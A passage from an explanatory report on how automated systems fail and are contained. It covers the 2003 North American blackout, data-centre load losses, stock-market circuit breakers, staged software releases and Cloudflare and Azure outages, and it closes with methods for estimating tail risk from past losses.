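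Data centres ride out such dips on batteries or flywheels, then start diesel generators if the grid does not recover. Many battery systems return to grid power as soon as the voltage recovers. But many sites also had a rule that counted dips. Typically, three dips in one minute moved the site to backup power until someone reconnected it by hand. Bauer (2025), in *Large Load Disturbance & Industry Efforts*, calls this "3 strikes you're out". When the third dip came, 16 seconds after the first, about 1,260 MW of load disconnected and stayed off for hours.

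The grid's relays cleared each fault properly, and the data centres' controls protected their computers. The automation error was in how the two systems interacted, which neither side had tested. NERC's timings suggest that a small change could have prevented most of the loss. No more than four dips fell within any one minute, so a threshold of five would not have been reached. Delaying the second and third reconnection attempts by 45 seconds would also have kept the count below three.

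The grid absorbed the disturbance without a blackout because it was large and had supply and demand to spare elsewhere. Frequency peaked at 60.047 Hz and returned to normal in about four minutes. Voltage rose to 7% above normal, and operators brought it down by switching off equipment that was supporting it. If all the lost demand had returned suddenly, it could have caused a second disturbance, so NERC wants operators to agree in advance how quickly large customers may reconnect.

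Similar events have since become larger. PJM, which runs the grid in Virginia and a dozen other states, lost another 1,500 MW of demand in February 2025. Howland (2026), in *PJM eyes data center, crypto reliability requirements*, reports that PJM lost 3,800 MW on 22 July 2026, the most in its history. PJM brought supply and demand back within limits in nine minutes, well inside the 30 minutes that NERC allows.

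Regulators began moving from advice to binding rules that July, when the US federal energy regulator, FERC, told NERC to write mandatory standards for data centres and other computing sites (Patel, 2026, *FERC Orders Mandatory NERC Reliability Standards*). The draft that passed NERC's final ballot in October covers sites of at least 50 MW connected at 100 kV or more (Walton, 2026, *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption*). NERC and PJM sent separate proposals to FERC in November (Patel, 2026, *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*), and the standards need FERC's approval to become binding.

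### August 2003: a slow failure, then a fast one

Operators of the Iberian grid had about a minute and a half to respond. On 14 August 2003, operators in Ohio had nearly two hours, but their computers did not alert them. The blackout that followed cut off 61,800 MW of demand and about 50 million people in eight US states and Ontario, according to the 2004 final report of the official investigation by the U.S.–Canada Power System Outage Task Force.

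At 2.14 p.m., alarm software stalled at FirstEnergy, an Ohio electricity company. The control room received no further alarms and no warning that they had stopped. At 2.41 the server running the software failed, and a backup automatically took over its programs, including the stalled one. The backup failed 13 minutes later. General Electric, which made the software, later traced the stall to a race condition, the same type of fault that disabled Amazon's database service in 2025.

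Between 3.05 and 3.41, three major lines sagged into trees that FirstEnergy had not trimmed enough, and tripped. The first was carrying only 44% of its rated load. Its current shifted to the others, and the second tripped at 88% and the third at 93%. Neighbouring operators phoned FirstEnergy about signs of trouble, but its staff saw no alarms and discounted the calls. The regional coordinator might have noticed, but its monitoring tool was not working for most of the afternoon, partly because an engineer had forgotten to switch its automatic mode back on.

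Smaller lines then overloaded and failed in turn. Just before 4.06, a relay disconnected another major line, Sammis–Star, because its heavy current and low voltage resembled those of a short circuit, although there was none. Power surged along other routes around the Great Lakes, and by 4.13 more than 500 generating units had shut down.

The contact with trees and the overloading were ordinary physical problems, and relays of that design are known to mistake overloads for short circuits. The clearest automation error was that the alarms failed without operators noticing, which let the slow phase continue. The task force estimated that cutting 1,500 MW of demand around Cleveland and Akron before Sammis–Star tripped could have prevented the wider blackout. Once that line tripped, the cascade was too fast for anyone to stop by hand.

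Physical barriers stopped the disturbance instead. Relays split the region into islands, some of which had enough generation to keep running. One in western New York, with large hydroelectric stations at Niagara and on the St Lawrence River, kept supplying about 5,700 MW of demand and helped operators restart the rest of the region. Even so, parts of the United States waited four days for power, and Ontario had rolling blackouts for more than a week.

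### Deaths and economic losses

Estimates of the cost of the 2003 blackout in the United States range from $4 billion to $10 billion, according to the task force. ICF Consulting valued the roughly 920,000 megawatt-hours that customers did not receive at 80 to 120 times the retail price, which gives $6.8 billion to $10.3 billion. This result depends almost entirely on the multiplier. Anderson Economic Group instead added up lost earnings, spoiled goods and the extra costs of utilities and public agencies, and reached $4.5 billion to $8.2 billion. The two ranges overlap even though the methods are very different, so a total in the billions is fairly secure.

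A rough early estimate by the employers' federation CEOE put Spain's loss in 2025 at about €1.6 billion, or 0.1% of annual output. García-Juez (2026), in *La CNMC más avara fija en 38,7 millones los costes de reposición*, reports a much smaller €38.7 million, but this covers only the cost of restoring the supply.

Deaths are harder to count. Press reports linked at least seven deaths in Spain and one in Portugal to the 2025 blackout, from causes such as generator fumes and candle fires. For the 2003 blackout in New York City, Anderson and Bell (2012) compared deaths during the blackout with the number expected for the season and weather, and found about 90 more, a rise of 28%. Most of these extra deaths were from illness rather than accidents. A count of individual cases would miss many such deaths, so the Iberian figure is probably too low, and comparing it with the New York figure does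 not show which blackout was deadlier.

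## Trading halts, hard limits and staged releases: how well they contain errors

The relays that split the North American grid into islands in 2003 contained the blackout before anyone knew its cause. Stock exchanges, brokers and software companies also use controls that work without a diagnosis. Each control acts mainly on one part of the loss formula, so it may stop one kind of accident and do nothing about another.

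| Control | What it reduces | Where it helps little |
|---|---|---|
| Trading halt or kill switch | T, the time to stop | Faults that reach every machine within seconds |
| Hard limit | Total harm, however long the fault lasts | Many small errors by separate users, each within its own limit |
| Staged release | n, the systems acting on the error | Faults that stay hidden until the release is complete |
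| Rollback or trade cancellation | c, the cost of repair, and lasting damage | Losses that nobody can reverse, such as missed flights |

A kill switch stops a system at once, before anyone has diagnosed the fault. A rollback returns the system to an earlier version.

### Market-wide halts, price bands and pre-trade checks

US exchanges stop trading in every share when the S&P 500 index falls far enough below its previous close. A 7% fall stops trading for 15 minutes, a 13% fall stops it for another 15, and a 20% fall ends trading for the day. The first two halts can each happen only once a day, and only before 3:25 p.m. New York time.

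*Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021) describes how the exchanges reached these thresholds by trial and error. They introduced the first halts in 1988, after the previous year's crash. In 1997 a fall of 4.5% triggered a halt, and the industry thought the threshold was far too sensitive. The exchanges raised the first threshold to 10%, so the 9% plunge of May 2010 did not trigger a halt. They adopted the current thresholds in 2012, and the SEC's *Notice of Filing of Amendment No. 1 and Order Granting Accelerated Approval* (2022) made them permanent.

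Individual stocks have price bands, which block trades too far from the stock's average price over the previous five minutes. WatersTechnology's *SEC Modifies 'Flash Crash' Circuit Breaker Rules* gives the limits as 5% for large companies and some heavily traded funds, and 10% for other stocks. A large company's stock that has averaged $100 can trade between $95 and $105. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in that stock pauses for five minutes. The bands were originally twice as wide near the opening and close, but the SEC's *Order Approving the Eighteenth Amendment to the National Market System Plan* (2019) removed most of that extra width.

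The market access rule requires a broker's software to check orders before they reach an exchange and reject any that would exceed a preset credit or capital limit or that appear to be mistakes. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) gives the example of a faulty program that sends 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20. If nobody notices for two minutes, the program sends 120,000 orders worth $720 million. A $10 million limit would block further orders in under two seconds, so the exposure would not depend on how quickly staff noticed. Knight Capital traded without such a limit even though the rule was already in force.

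### 24 August 2015: the halt that did not happen

On 24 August 2015, after a sell-off in Asia, the most heavily traded fund tracking the S&P 500 fell 7.8% within five minutes of the opening. The market-wide halt did not start, because the official index showed a fall of only 5.2%. According to an SEC staff summary reprinted in Hedge Fund Alpha's *Equity Market Volatility*, the gap arose because the index used prices from each stock's home exchange. The New York Stock Exchange opens some stocks partly by hand on volatile days, and by 9.35 it had opened only 38% of its S&P 500 companies. For the rest, the index was still using Friday's closing prices.

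The missed halt may not have done much harm. The fund was back above its opening price by 9.40, so a halt at 7% might have stopped trading for 15 minutes near the market's low, just before it recovered.

The price bands operated, but they were sometimes a hindrance. InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide* reports 1,278 pauses, of which 1,058 were in 327 exchange-traded products, an average of more than three each. These products are mostly funds that trade like shares, and 80% of them had no pauses. Gerig and Murphy's *The Determinants of ETF Trading Pauses on August 24th, 2015* attributes the funds' pauses to a surge in trading combined with a shortage of liquidity.

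Some of the repeated pauses came from the rules. According to Financial Advisor Magazine's *NYSE Arca Rules Partly Responsible for August ETF Rout, SEC Says*, one exchange's narrow limits on reopening prices slowed the funds' recovery and may have caused further pauses. The starting price for the bands could also be wrong. If a stock had no opening trade, the exchanges used the midpoint between the best offers to buy and sell. Suppose a fund is worth $48, but the only offers are to buy at $10 and sell at $50. The midpoint is $30, and even a 20% band would block trading at the correct price. The SEC reports that most pauses occurred in securities with no opening trade, and that the exchanges changed the midpoint rule in July 2016.

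### March 2020: four halts in eight trading days

The market-wide halt stopped trading four times in March 2020, as the pandemic spread. The table shows falls in the S&P 500 from the previous close.

| Date | Time of halt | Lowest point of the day | Close |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9.34 a.m. | −8.0% | −7.6% |
| 12 March | 9.35 a.m. | −9.6% | −9.5% |
| 16 March | 9.30 a.m., one second after the opening | −12.2% | −12.0% |
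| 18 March | 12.56 p.m. | −9.8% | −5.2% |

The mechanism worked. The exchanges stopped trading in more than 9,000 securities, and every S&P 500 stock reopened within 15 minutes of the end of each halt. On 16 March the index showed a 7% fall before most of its stocks had opened on their home exchanges, so it must no longer have relied on old closing prices, as it had in 2015.

It is harder to tell whether the halts calmed traders. The MWCB Working Group concluded that they probably did, because prices became steadier after trading resumed. But three of the halts came within six minutes of the opening, when prices are usually most erratic and would have settled somewhat anyway. In addition, the group's members were exchanges, advised by trading and investment firms, so they were judging their own rules.

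*Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* uses a comparison group to estimate the halts' effect. Just after trading resumed, prices were more volatile and the gap between buying and selling prices was wider, but investors also bought more of the hardest-hit stocks. The study concludes that the halts helped to stabilise the market. That seems a fair reading, though the benefit was modest. A pause gives buyers time to arrive but doesn't change the bad news behind a sell-off, and prices fell further after every halt.

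Exchanges can also undo trades. Options exchanges cancelled about 5,000 trades that went through after the four halts had begun. After the 2010 crash, regulators and exchanges proposed setting the threshold for cancellations in advance. In events affecting more than 20 stocks, exchanges would cancel trades at least 30% away from a reference price, PLANSPONSOR reported. A threshold set in advance is fairer than one that exchanges choose on the evening of a crash, but cancellation still moves some losses to other people. If a trader buys a share at $60 and resells it at $95, and the exchange cancels only the purchase, the trader has sold a share they no longer own.

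### Whether an approaching halt speeds up selling

An investor who expects trading to stop may sell early to avoid being locked in. If enough investors do this, they make the halt more likely, which economists call the "magnet effect". *Circuit Breakers and Market Volatility* (Subrahmanyam, 1994) showed in theory that halts could worsen price swings in this way. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) presents a model in which volatility rises sharply as the market nears the halt threshold, and reports supporting evidence from market data. In that model, halts can leave investors better or worse off.

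In January 2016 China introduced rules that halted trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and closed the market for the day after a 7% fall. The market reached both thresholds on 4 January, the first day, and again on 7 January, when it closed within half an hour of opening. Regulators suspended the rules that evening. A committee advising the SEC later cited evidence that selling in China had intensified as the fall approached 7%, and it recommended raising the first US threshold to 10%.

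The MWCB Working Group rejected that advice. It pointed out that the S&P 500 fell 6.07% on 11 March 2020 without reaching 7%, and that none of the four falls that passed 7% reached 13%. A study by the World Federation of Exchanges, an industry body, also found that traders tended to hold back from aggressive trading just before the halts rather than rushing to sell.

This evidence is thin. The market fell at least 6% on only five days in the group's comparison, and on four of them it went on to fall 7%. On three of those four days, it reached the 7% threshold so soon after the opening that investors had little time to see it approaching in stock trading. The only good test is the fall on 18 March, which took about two hours.

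The design of the halts probably explains much of the disagreement. China's two thresholds were only two percentage points apart, and the second closed the market until the next day. The United States had a similar design on 27 October 1997. Trading stopped after a 4.5% fall, resumed at 3.06 p.m., and stopped for the day 24 minutes later when the fall passed 7%. The industry suspected that the nearby second threshold had added to the selling. Investors have much less reason to rush when the next threshold is six points away and triggers only a 15-minute pause. The current US 20% threshold closes the market for the day, as China's second one did, but no fall has reached it.

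### Staged releases

A trading halt acts after an error has begun to spread, whereas a staged release limits its spread from the start. Suppose a company sends a faulty change to 1% of its machines, then 5%, 25% and finally 100%. At each of the first three stages, its checks have an 80% chance of catching the fault and stopping the release.

| Stage the fault reaches | Probability | Machines exposed | Probability × exposure |
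|---|---|---|---|
| First | 80% | 1% | 0.8% |
| Second | 20% × 80% = 16% | 5% | 0.8% |
| Third | 20% × 20% × 80% = 3.2% | 25% | 0.8% |
| All machines | 20% × 20% × 20% = 0.8% | 100% | 0.8% |
| Expected exposure | | | 3.2% |

On average, a faulty change reaches 3.2% of machines, compared with 100% if the company releases it everywhere at once. About one faulty change in 125 still reaches every machine.

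The calculation assumes that the fault shows itself before the next stage begins, that the checks succeed or fail independently, and that they work as well on a few machines as on many. It also assumes that a typical machine in the first group resembles the rest. If these assumptions fail, the protection weakens quickly:

| What goes wrong | Expected exposure | Chance of reaching all machines |
|---|---|---|
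| Nothing | 3.2% | 0.8% |
| The fault is invisible at the first stage | 12% | 4% |
| The fault is invisible at the first two stages | 40% | 20% |
| A fault that the first check misses also escapes the others | 20.8% | 20% |
| One fault in ten is invisible at all three stages | 12.9% | 10.7% |
| The fault appears only after the release is complete | 100% | 100% |

In the second-to-last case, the tenth of faults that are hidden account for more than three-quarters of the expected exposure. Improving the checks for visible faults would therefore help much less than finding ways to reveal the hidden ones. The fault in Google's quota check of June 2025 was hidden because nothing ran the faulty lines during the release.

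A staged release can also fail to contain a fault that appears slowly. If each stage lasts an hour and a fault takes four hours to appear, every machine has the change before the first one fails. With six-hour stages, the same fault would appear during the first stage, when only 1% of machines had the change. In early 2026, a slow release partly contained a faulty change to an Amazon Web Services product that connects customers' private networks to the company's own. Outage Roundup (2026) quotes the company as saying that the release took about 12 hours, so only some customers had trouble before engineers noticed the wider effects.

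The controls that separate the stages can also fail. On 30 September 2026, Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, lost some of the connections between its data centres and customers' own networks. *Azure status history* (Microsoft Azure, 2026) explains that a temporary restriction had paused updates to the equipment handling these connections. When the restriction expired, many updates resumed at once and overloaded the service that supplied the equipment's settings. Azure normally updates one of a pair of machines and waits until it is healthy before updating the other. But its checks marked machines as healthy before they had recovered their settings, so Azure updated the second machine while the first was still unusable.

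### Cloudflare's "Code Orange: Fail Small"

After an outage in November 2025 and a shorter one on 5 December, Cloudflare put other work aside for a programme called "Code Orange: Fail Small", which included extending staged release from code to settings. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025) identifies a weakness behind both outages: the company released new code in stages, starting with its own employees, and could reverse a bad release automatically, but it sent settings changes to 90% of its servers within seconds.

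Cloudflare announced in spring 2026 that the programme was complete. A new tool, Snapstone, packages a change to settings or data, releases it gradually and reverses it automatically if the servers' health declines. Cloudflare has also begun running separate copies of some services for different groups of customers. Changes to one of these services go to customers on the free plan first, so those customers bear more of the risk of a bad release.

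Other reforms limit the harm when a bad file still gets through. If a program cannot read a new file, it now keeps using the most recent version that worked. If no such version is available, the program either lets traffic through without the usual check ("fail open") or blocks it ("fail closed"), depending on which would do less harm. In November, using the previous file would only have left Cloudflare's bot scores slightly out of date.

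This fallback detects files that a program cannot read, but it can miss a readable file with wrong contents. Returning to an old file may also be dangerous if the new one was meant to block an attack or remove a former employee's access. The fallback also has to start quickly. On Azure in September 2026, the affected machines returned to their last known good settings only after trying for about 30 minutes to fetch new ones.

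Cloudflare says the November fault would now affect only a small percentage of traffic before its systems caught it. This is plausible because the bad file crashed programs immediately. A fault that took longer to show would be harder to catch, because Cloudflare replaces this kind of data every few minutes, so each stage of the release can last only a minute or two.

The programme also caused an outage in February 2026, when a deletion task withdrew 1,100 address blocks. Cloudflare's engineers had written the task to replace a risky manual step, as Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on Feb 20 Cloudflare outage* (2026) points out. Tuber and Trumic describe plans for an automatic stop when changes are too fast or too broad. At the rate the task ran, a limit of 100 deletions would have stopped it in less than five minutes.

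### When a security fix cannot wait

Releasing a security fix slowly leaves the machines still waiting for it open to attack. Cloudflare's outage of 5 December 2025 began with such a fix. Researchers had disclosed a serious flaw in React, a widely used tool for building websites, so Cloudflare wanted its filters to inspect larger web requests for attacks. Cloudflare (2025) reports that engineers released this change gradually. They then found that an internal testing tool could not handle the larger requests, so they turned it off through a system that changes settings everywhere at once. Websites accounting for 28% of Cloudflare's traffic then returned errors for about 25 minutes.

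The urgency of the security fix did little to justify turning off the testing tool instantly. Engineers had released the fix itself in stages, and the tool had no effect on customers, so they could have turned it off just as gradually.

Staging a security fix sometimes conflicts with protecting machines quickly, and the right pace then depends on how fast attackers work. In an invented example, a fix has a 1% chance of containing a fault that costs £500 for each machine it reaches. Staging cuts the expected share of machines that a fault would reach from 100% to 3.2%, which saves an average of £4.84 per machine. Attackers break into one in 10,000 unprotected machines every hour, at a cost of £10,000 each, so each hour of delay costs an average of £1 per machine.

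If each of the first three stages lasts an hour, the average machine waits about 2.7 hours, which costs £2.70, and the staged release is worthwhile. With four-hour stages, the wait costs nearly £11, and releasing everywhere at once would be better. If attackers work ten times faster, staging is worthwhile only if each stage is shorter than about 11 minutes. Even a first stage that short can catch a fault like CrowdStrike's, which crashed computers almost at once, so shortening the stages is usually a better response to an urgent flaw than skipping them.

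### The costs of a kill switch

Cloudflare turned off its testing tool with a kill switch that engineers had used before to stop misbehaving filter rules, but never on a rule that ran other rules. The switch correctly skipped the rule, but another part of the program then tried to read the rule's results and crashed because there were none. The command reached the whole network within about a minute, and automated alerts followed two minutes later. A kill switch needs testing on every kind of thing it might stop, because it acts everywhere at once and people use it in a hurry.

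False alarms are a more common problem. Under the first single-stock halts, introduced after the 2010 crash, one mistaken trade could stop trading in a stock. Bloomberg Law's *Clearly Erroneous Trades, Circuit Breakers, and Related Developments* lists Intel, Citigroup and Cisco among the companies whose shares stopped trading for this reason. Price bands largely prevent this by blocking the mistaken trade.

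Even an accurate alarm can produce mostly false alerts if real emergencies are rare. Suppose a trading program runs out of control on one day in 1,000. An alarm that always detects this, but also goes off on 1% of normal days, produces about ten false alerts for each real one. Staff may then learn to ignore it. Automating the response avoids that problem but can turn a false alert into an outage. On 29 September 2026, a day before its network failure, Azure's AI services in Sweden had problems because an overloaded program could not reach its database. Automatic checks treated copies of the program as broken and kept restarting them, which put more load on the rest. The problem lasted nearly six hours, and service began to recover only after engineers changed the check.

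A halt can also trap investors in their positions. Someone who has borrowed to buy a fund can't sell it during a pause, even if the lender is demanding repayment. A market-wide halt also stops trading on the options exchanges, as the MWCB Working Group explains, so investors can't buy protection there.

Whoever controls a kill switch can misuse it, such as to escape a losing trade, and a thief who steals the right login can shut down every customer at once. Restricting access reduces this danger but makes emergencies last longer. In both of its late-2025 outages, Cloudflare's own security systems kept engineers from tools they needed. Only a handful of people had emergency access, and some internal systems were also down. Cloudflare has since built backup ways into 18 important services, and more than 200 people practised using them in April 2026. Wider access also gives a thief more logins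 to steal. Requiring two people to approve the most drastic commands would reduce that risk but add a short delay.

Customers may still have no way to reverse a shutdown. In the February 2026 outage, Laravel, which hosts software for other companies, tried to restore its own addresses through Cloudflare's control panel at about 19:40 UTC, but the panel had locked them as withdrawn. Laravel had to wait more than two hours for Cloudflare to fix the problem (Laravel, 2026).

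### Human approval and automatic limits

Human approval cannot keep up with a fast system. At five seconds per order, a person would need about four working weeks to check the 120,000 orders placed in two minutes in the SEC's example. Manual steps also caused delays, though much shorter ones, during the trading halts of March 2020. Share trading stopped automatically, but CME Group stopped related futures by hand after hearing of each halt on a conference call. This took about a minute each time, and traders bought and sold some 4,400 contracts in the meantime.

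Automatic limits depend on well-chosen thresholds and accurate data. The August 2015 halt failed because its index was out of date. *Market Access Rule*, from FINRA, the body that oversees US brokers, reports that some firms set their limits unreasonably high, leave out certain types of order, or fail to add up a customer's activity across several systems. Others raise a limit for the day without proper approval or without making sure it returns to normal, much as Citigroup left its price limit at 15% after the pandemic.

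People are more useful before and after the fast part of an accident than during it. They can choose the limits when nobody is under pressure, and approve actions that are rare, slow or hard to undo, such as raising a limit or deleting a live system. FINRA recommends that staff record their reasons whenever they release an order that a soft block stopped, and that a supervisor review those reasons separately.

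Restarting a paused system also needs more care than stopping it, because a backlog may have built up. Azure's updates resumed automatically in September 2026 when a restriction expired, and Microsoft now plans to restart paused updates in stages.

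## Measuring tail risk from past losses

To decide how strict a limit to set or how much to spend on a kill switch, a company needs to estimate how often large losses happen and how large they get. It can't get this from the average yearly loss alone, because the same average can come from many small losses or from one that closes the firm, as in the earlier example of the clerk and the servers.

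A firm's own loss records may not reveal a tail risk. For example, a hypothetical firm has $3 million in reserve. Its clerks make about a hundred errors a year at $10,000 each, which costs about $1 million a year. Its software makes one serious error a decade on average, at $5 million each. That averages only $0.5 million a year, but a single error could ruin the firm. If software errors arrive at random, there is a 37% chance that a decade of records contains none and so shows an average software loss of zero.

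### How multiplication skews losses

The loss formula multiplies four factors (systems affected, actions per unit of time, harm per action and time to stop), and nobody knows all of them in advance. Suppose each factor is equally likely to be three times its usual value or a third of it, independently, and the loss is £100,000 when two are high and two are low.

| Factors that are high | Probability | Loss |
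|---|---|---|
| Four | 1 in 16 | £8.1 million |
| Three | 4 in 16 | £900,000 |
| Two | 6 in 16 | £100,000 |
| One | 4 in 16 | £11,000 |
| None | 1 in 16 | £1,200 |

Eleven of the sixteen losses are £100,000 or less, but the average is about £772,000, and the worst case accounts for two-thirds of that average. In practice, the factors may rise together, because a fault that reaches more machines can take longer to stop. That would make the worst case more likely than the table implies.

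When a loss is the product of many independent factors, it tends towards a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the loss follows a bell curve. *Modeling Local Exploit Hazard* (2026), which proposes a way to estimate a company's risk from cyberattacks, uses this distribution for the cost of each incident. A simulation repeatedly draws a number of incidents and a cost for each one, then calculates how often the total exceeds any given amount. The lognormal distribution captures the skew in losses but, according to the paper, understates the extreme tail.

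### Value at risk, expected shortfall and the power law

Risk managers commonly use two measures of bad outcomes. Value at risk at the 99% level is the loss that only the worst 1% of periods exceed. Expected shortfall is the average loss in those worst periods. (Kohli's measure of synchronised selling by AI agents was a value at risk for five-day periods.)

Imagine two brokers that each lose at most $1 million on 990 days out of 1,000. The first loses $2 million on each of its ten worst days. The second loses $1.1 million on nine of its ten worst days and $100 million on the other. Both have a value at risk of about $1 million, but the expected shortfall is $2 million for the first broker and about $11 million for the second.

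To estimate losses larger than any on record, analysts fit a curve to the largest known losses and extend it. The most common choice is a power law:

P(loss > x) ∝ x^(−α)

The exponent α is the tail index, and a lower α means a heavier tail. If α is above 1 and the power law holds beyond the value at risk, then:

expected shortfall = value at risk × α ÷ (α − 1)

| α | A loss ten times larger is rarer by a factor of | A loss 100 times larger is rarer by a factor of | Expected shortfall ÷ value at risk |
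|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1,000 | 1 million | 1.5 |
| 1.3 | 20 | 400 | 4.3 |
| 1 | 10 | 100 | No finite value |
| 0.7 | 5 | 25 | No finite value |

Published exponents are not always directly comparable, because some researchers report the exponent of the probability density, which is α + 1, instead of the tail index α. For example, a density exponent of 2.3 and a tail index of 1.3 describe the same data.

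### Estimating α from the largest losses

The usual method is the Hill estimator. An analyst chooses a threshold u, keeps the k losses above it, and calculates:

α ≈ k ÷ [ln(x₁/u) + ln(x₂/u) + … + ln(x_k/u)]

Suppose the threshold is $1 million and five losses exceed it: $1.2 million, $1.5 million, $2 million, $4 million and $20 million. The natural logarithms of these losses, measured in millions, add up to 5.66, so the estimate of α is 5 ÷ 5.66, or about 0.88. The standard error is roughly α ÷ √k, or 0.39 here, so the true value could be anywhere from about 0.1 to 1.7. Without the $20 million loss, the estimate would be 1.5. Narrowing the uncertainty to 10% either way requires nearly 400 losses above the threshold, more than most companies will ever have.

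The other standard method, peaks over threshold, fits a more flexible curve to the amount y by which each loss exceeds the threshold. Chen and Wang (2024), in *Infinite-mean models in risk management*, give its formula:

P(excess > y) = (1 + ξy/β)^(−1/ξ)

Here β sets the scale and ξ the shape. If ξ is positive, the tail is a power law with α = 1/ξ. If ξ is zero, the tail is exponential and much thinner. If ξ is negative, losses have a maximum. The peaks-over-threshold method can therefore detect a thin tail or a maximum loss, whereas the Hill estimator assumes a power law.

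Both methods depend on the threshold. A low threshold includes ordinary losses that follow a different pattern, and a high one leaves few losses to work with. Analysts often try many thresholds and look for a range in which the estimate barely changes. Chen and Wang note that some data, including one set of AT&T share prices, have no such range.

An older shortcut is to plot a histogram on logarithmic scales and draw a straight line through it. Clauset, Shalizi and Newman (2007), in *Power-law distributions in empirical data*, tested this on 10,000 simulated values with a true α of 1.5. Lines through the histograms gave estimates of α between about 0.2 and 0.5, while the Hill estimator gave 1.50.

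### What follows when α is 1 or less

If α is 2 or less, the power law has no finite standard deviation, and if α is 1 or less, it has no finite average. Any real set of losses still has an average, but with α at 1 or less it doesn't converge as more losses are added, because a new largest loss can exceed all earlier losses combined. When α is 0.75, the typical average grows with the cube root of the number of losses, so it doubles when there are eight times as many losses.

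Risk sharing can also fail. If ten insurers split ten independent risks equally instead of each holding one, each insurer's chance of a given extreme loss changes by a factor of about 10^(1−α). Sharing cuts that chance by a factor of about 100 when α is 3, but roughly doubles it when α is 0.7, because each insurer is now exposed to ten possible disasters and a tenth of a disaster can still be ruinous. Chen and Wang warn that many familiar results in risk management fail or reverse when α is this low.

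No loss can be infinite, since the world contains a finite amount of money. Chen and Wang still defend models with an infinite average loss, because they often fit the data better and because adding a ceiling makes the results depend on the ceiling. If α is 0.75 and losses start at $1 million, the average is about $14 million with a ceiling of $1 billion and about $27 million with a ceiling of $10 billion. If α is 3, the average is $1.5 million with either ceiling. An estimate of α at or below 1 is best read as a sign that the average depends on a guess about the largest possible loss.

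In *Logarithmic resilience risk metrics that address the huge variations in blackout cost*, Ahmad and Dobson (2025) found that average blackout costs were hard to estimate from the records of five US electricity companies. They assumed that the largest possible event was a total blackout lasting a month, and extended a power law up to that limit. Even with 271 to 701 large events per company, the standard error of the average cost was between 66% and 170% of the average. They propose averaging the logarithm of each large event's cost, which they could estimate to within a standard error of 10%. They also advise against using expected shortfall for such data, because it is an average, but consider value at risk still valid.

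### Estimates for share prices, blackouts and operational losses

The best data are on share prices. *Inverse Cubic Law for the Distribution of Stock Price Variations* uses every trade on three US stock markets over two years, and *Time-Varying Tails* (Li and Peng, 2026) uses 36 years of daily falls in the S&P 500. For blackouts, Clauset and colleagues count the customers affected, as does *Emergence of scale-free blackout sizes in power grids* (2020), while Ahmad and Dobson estimate costs.

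Records of operational losses (the banking term for losses from failed systems, procedures or people) are much sparser. Chen and Wang summarise earlier studies of operational and cyber losses. In *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens* (2026), Henderson, Solomko and colleagues used an AI model to search insurance claims for incidents that hit more than one organisation, then counted the victims of each.

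| Measure of size | Data | α | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-term changes in share prices | US stocks, 1994–1995 | 2.84 ± 0.12 for falls, 3.10 ± 0.03 for rises | *Inverse Cubic Law for the Distribution of Stock Price Variations* |
| Daily falls in the S&P 500 | 1990 to June 2026 | About 3.3, moving between 2.4 and 4.6 | Li and Peng |
| Customers affected by US blackouts | 211 blackouts, 1984–2002 | 1.3 ± 0.3 | Clauset and colleagues |
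| Customers affected by US blackouts | 2002–2018 | 1.31 ± 0.08 | *Emergence of scale-free blackout sizes in power grids* |
| Customers' costs from power cuts | Five US companies, 6 to 17 years each | 0.73 (95% range 0.65–0.82) to 1.47 (1.3–1.6) | Ahmad and Dobson |
| Banks' operational losses | Eight lines of business | 0.7 to 1.2 | Chen and Wang |
| Cyber losses | Two earlier studies | 0.6 to 0.7 | Chen and Wang |
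| Victims of shared cyber incidents | Over 150 incidents, 2020–2024 | 0.74 (roughly 0.7 to 0.85) | Henderson and colleagues |

The figures for share prices agree fairly well with other work. *Towards Realistic and Interpretable Market Simulations* (2025) says estimates from several markets are consistently around 3. *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) gives a wider range of published estimates, from 2 to 5, and repeats a warning against treating them as too precise.

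Blackout costs have a heavier tail than the number of customers affected at four of the five companies. This is probably partly because cost depends on customers multiplied by hours without power, and multiplying two skewed quantities skews the result further. The fifth company, with an α of 1.47, serves a mainly urban area. Storms caused many of the largest events at these companies, so the estimates cover power cuts in general, not failures of automatic protection specifically.

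Six of the eight estimates for banks were below 1, but only two were below it by a statistically significant margin. *Risk exchange under infinite-mean Pareto models* (2024) adds that nobody can be sure that a real data set comes from a distribution with an infinite mean.

Estimates of tail risk for automated systems depend heavily on which category of loss is used. Knight Capital's loss happened on the stock market, but it was an operational loss, and the α for share prices is a poor guide to how often brokers' software fails. A loss ten times as large as Knight's would be 1,000 times rarer with the share-price α of 3, but only 5 to 16 times rarer with the operational α of 0.7 to 1.2. Even the operational figures are a rough substitute for data on automated errors, because none of these data sets separates those errors from other causes.

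### Other curves that fit nearly as well

Clauset and colleagues found that a power law was a plausible fit for the sizes of US blackouts. But only about 59 of the 211 blackouts were large enough to be in the tail, too few to rule out a lognormal curve, a stretched exponential (which falls faster than a power law but slower than an ordinary exponential) or even an ordinary exponential.

Curves that agree over the recorded range can disagree badly beyond it. Suppose a power law and a lognormal curve both put the yearly chance of a loss above $1 million at 10% and of one above $10 million at 1%:

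| Loss | Power law | Lognormal |
|---|---|---|
| Over $1 million | 1 in 10 | 1 in 10 |
| Over $10 million | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| Over $100 million | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 2,700 |
| Over $1 billion | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 200,000 |

Even if the power law is right, a small error in α matters more for larger events. *Large and Moderate Deviations for Conservative Tail-Index Estimation* (2026) gives the size of the effect. If the estimate of α is too high by a fraction θ, an event x times the threshold looks x^(θα) times rarer than it is. For the blackouts of 1984–2002, the tail begins at about 230,000 customers. If α is 1.3, a blackout affecting 23 million customers should happen about once in 125 years. But α is uncertain by ±0.3, so the estimate ranges from about once in 30 years to about once in 500.

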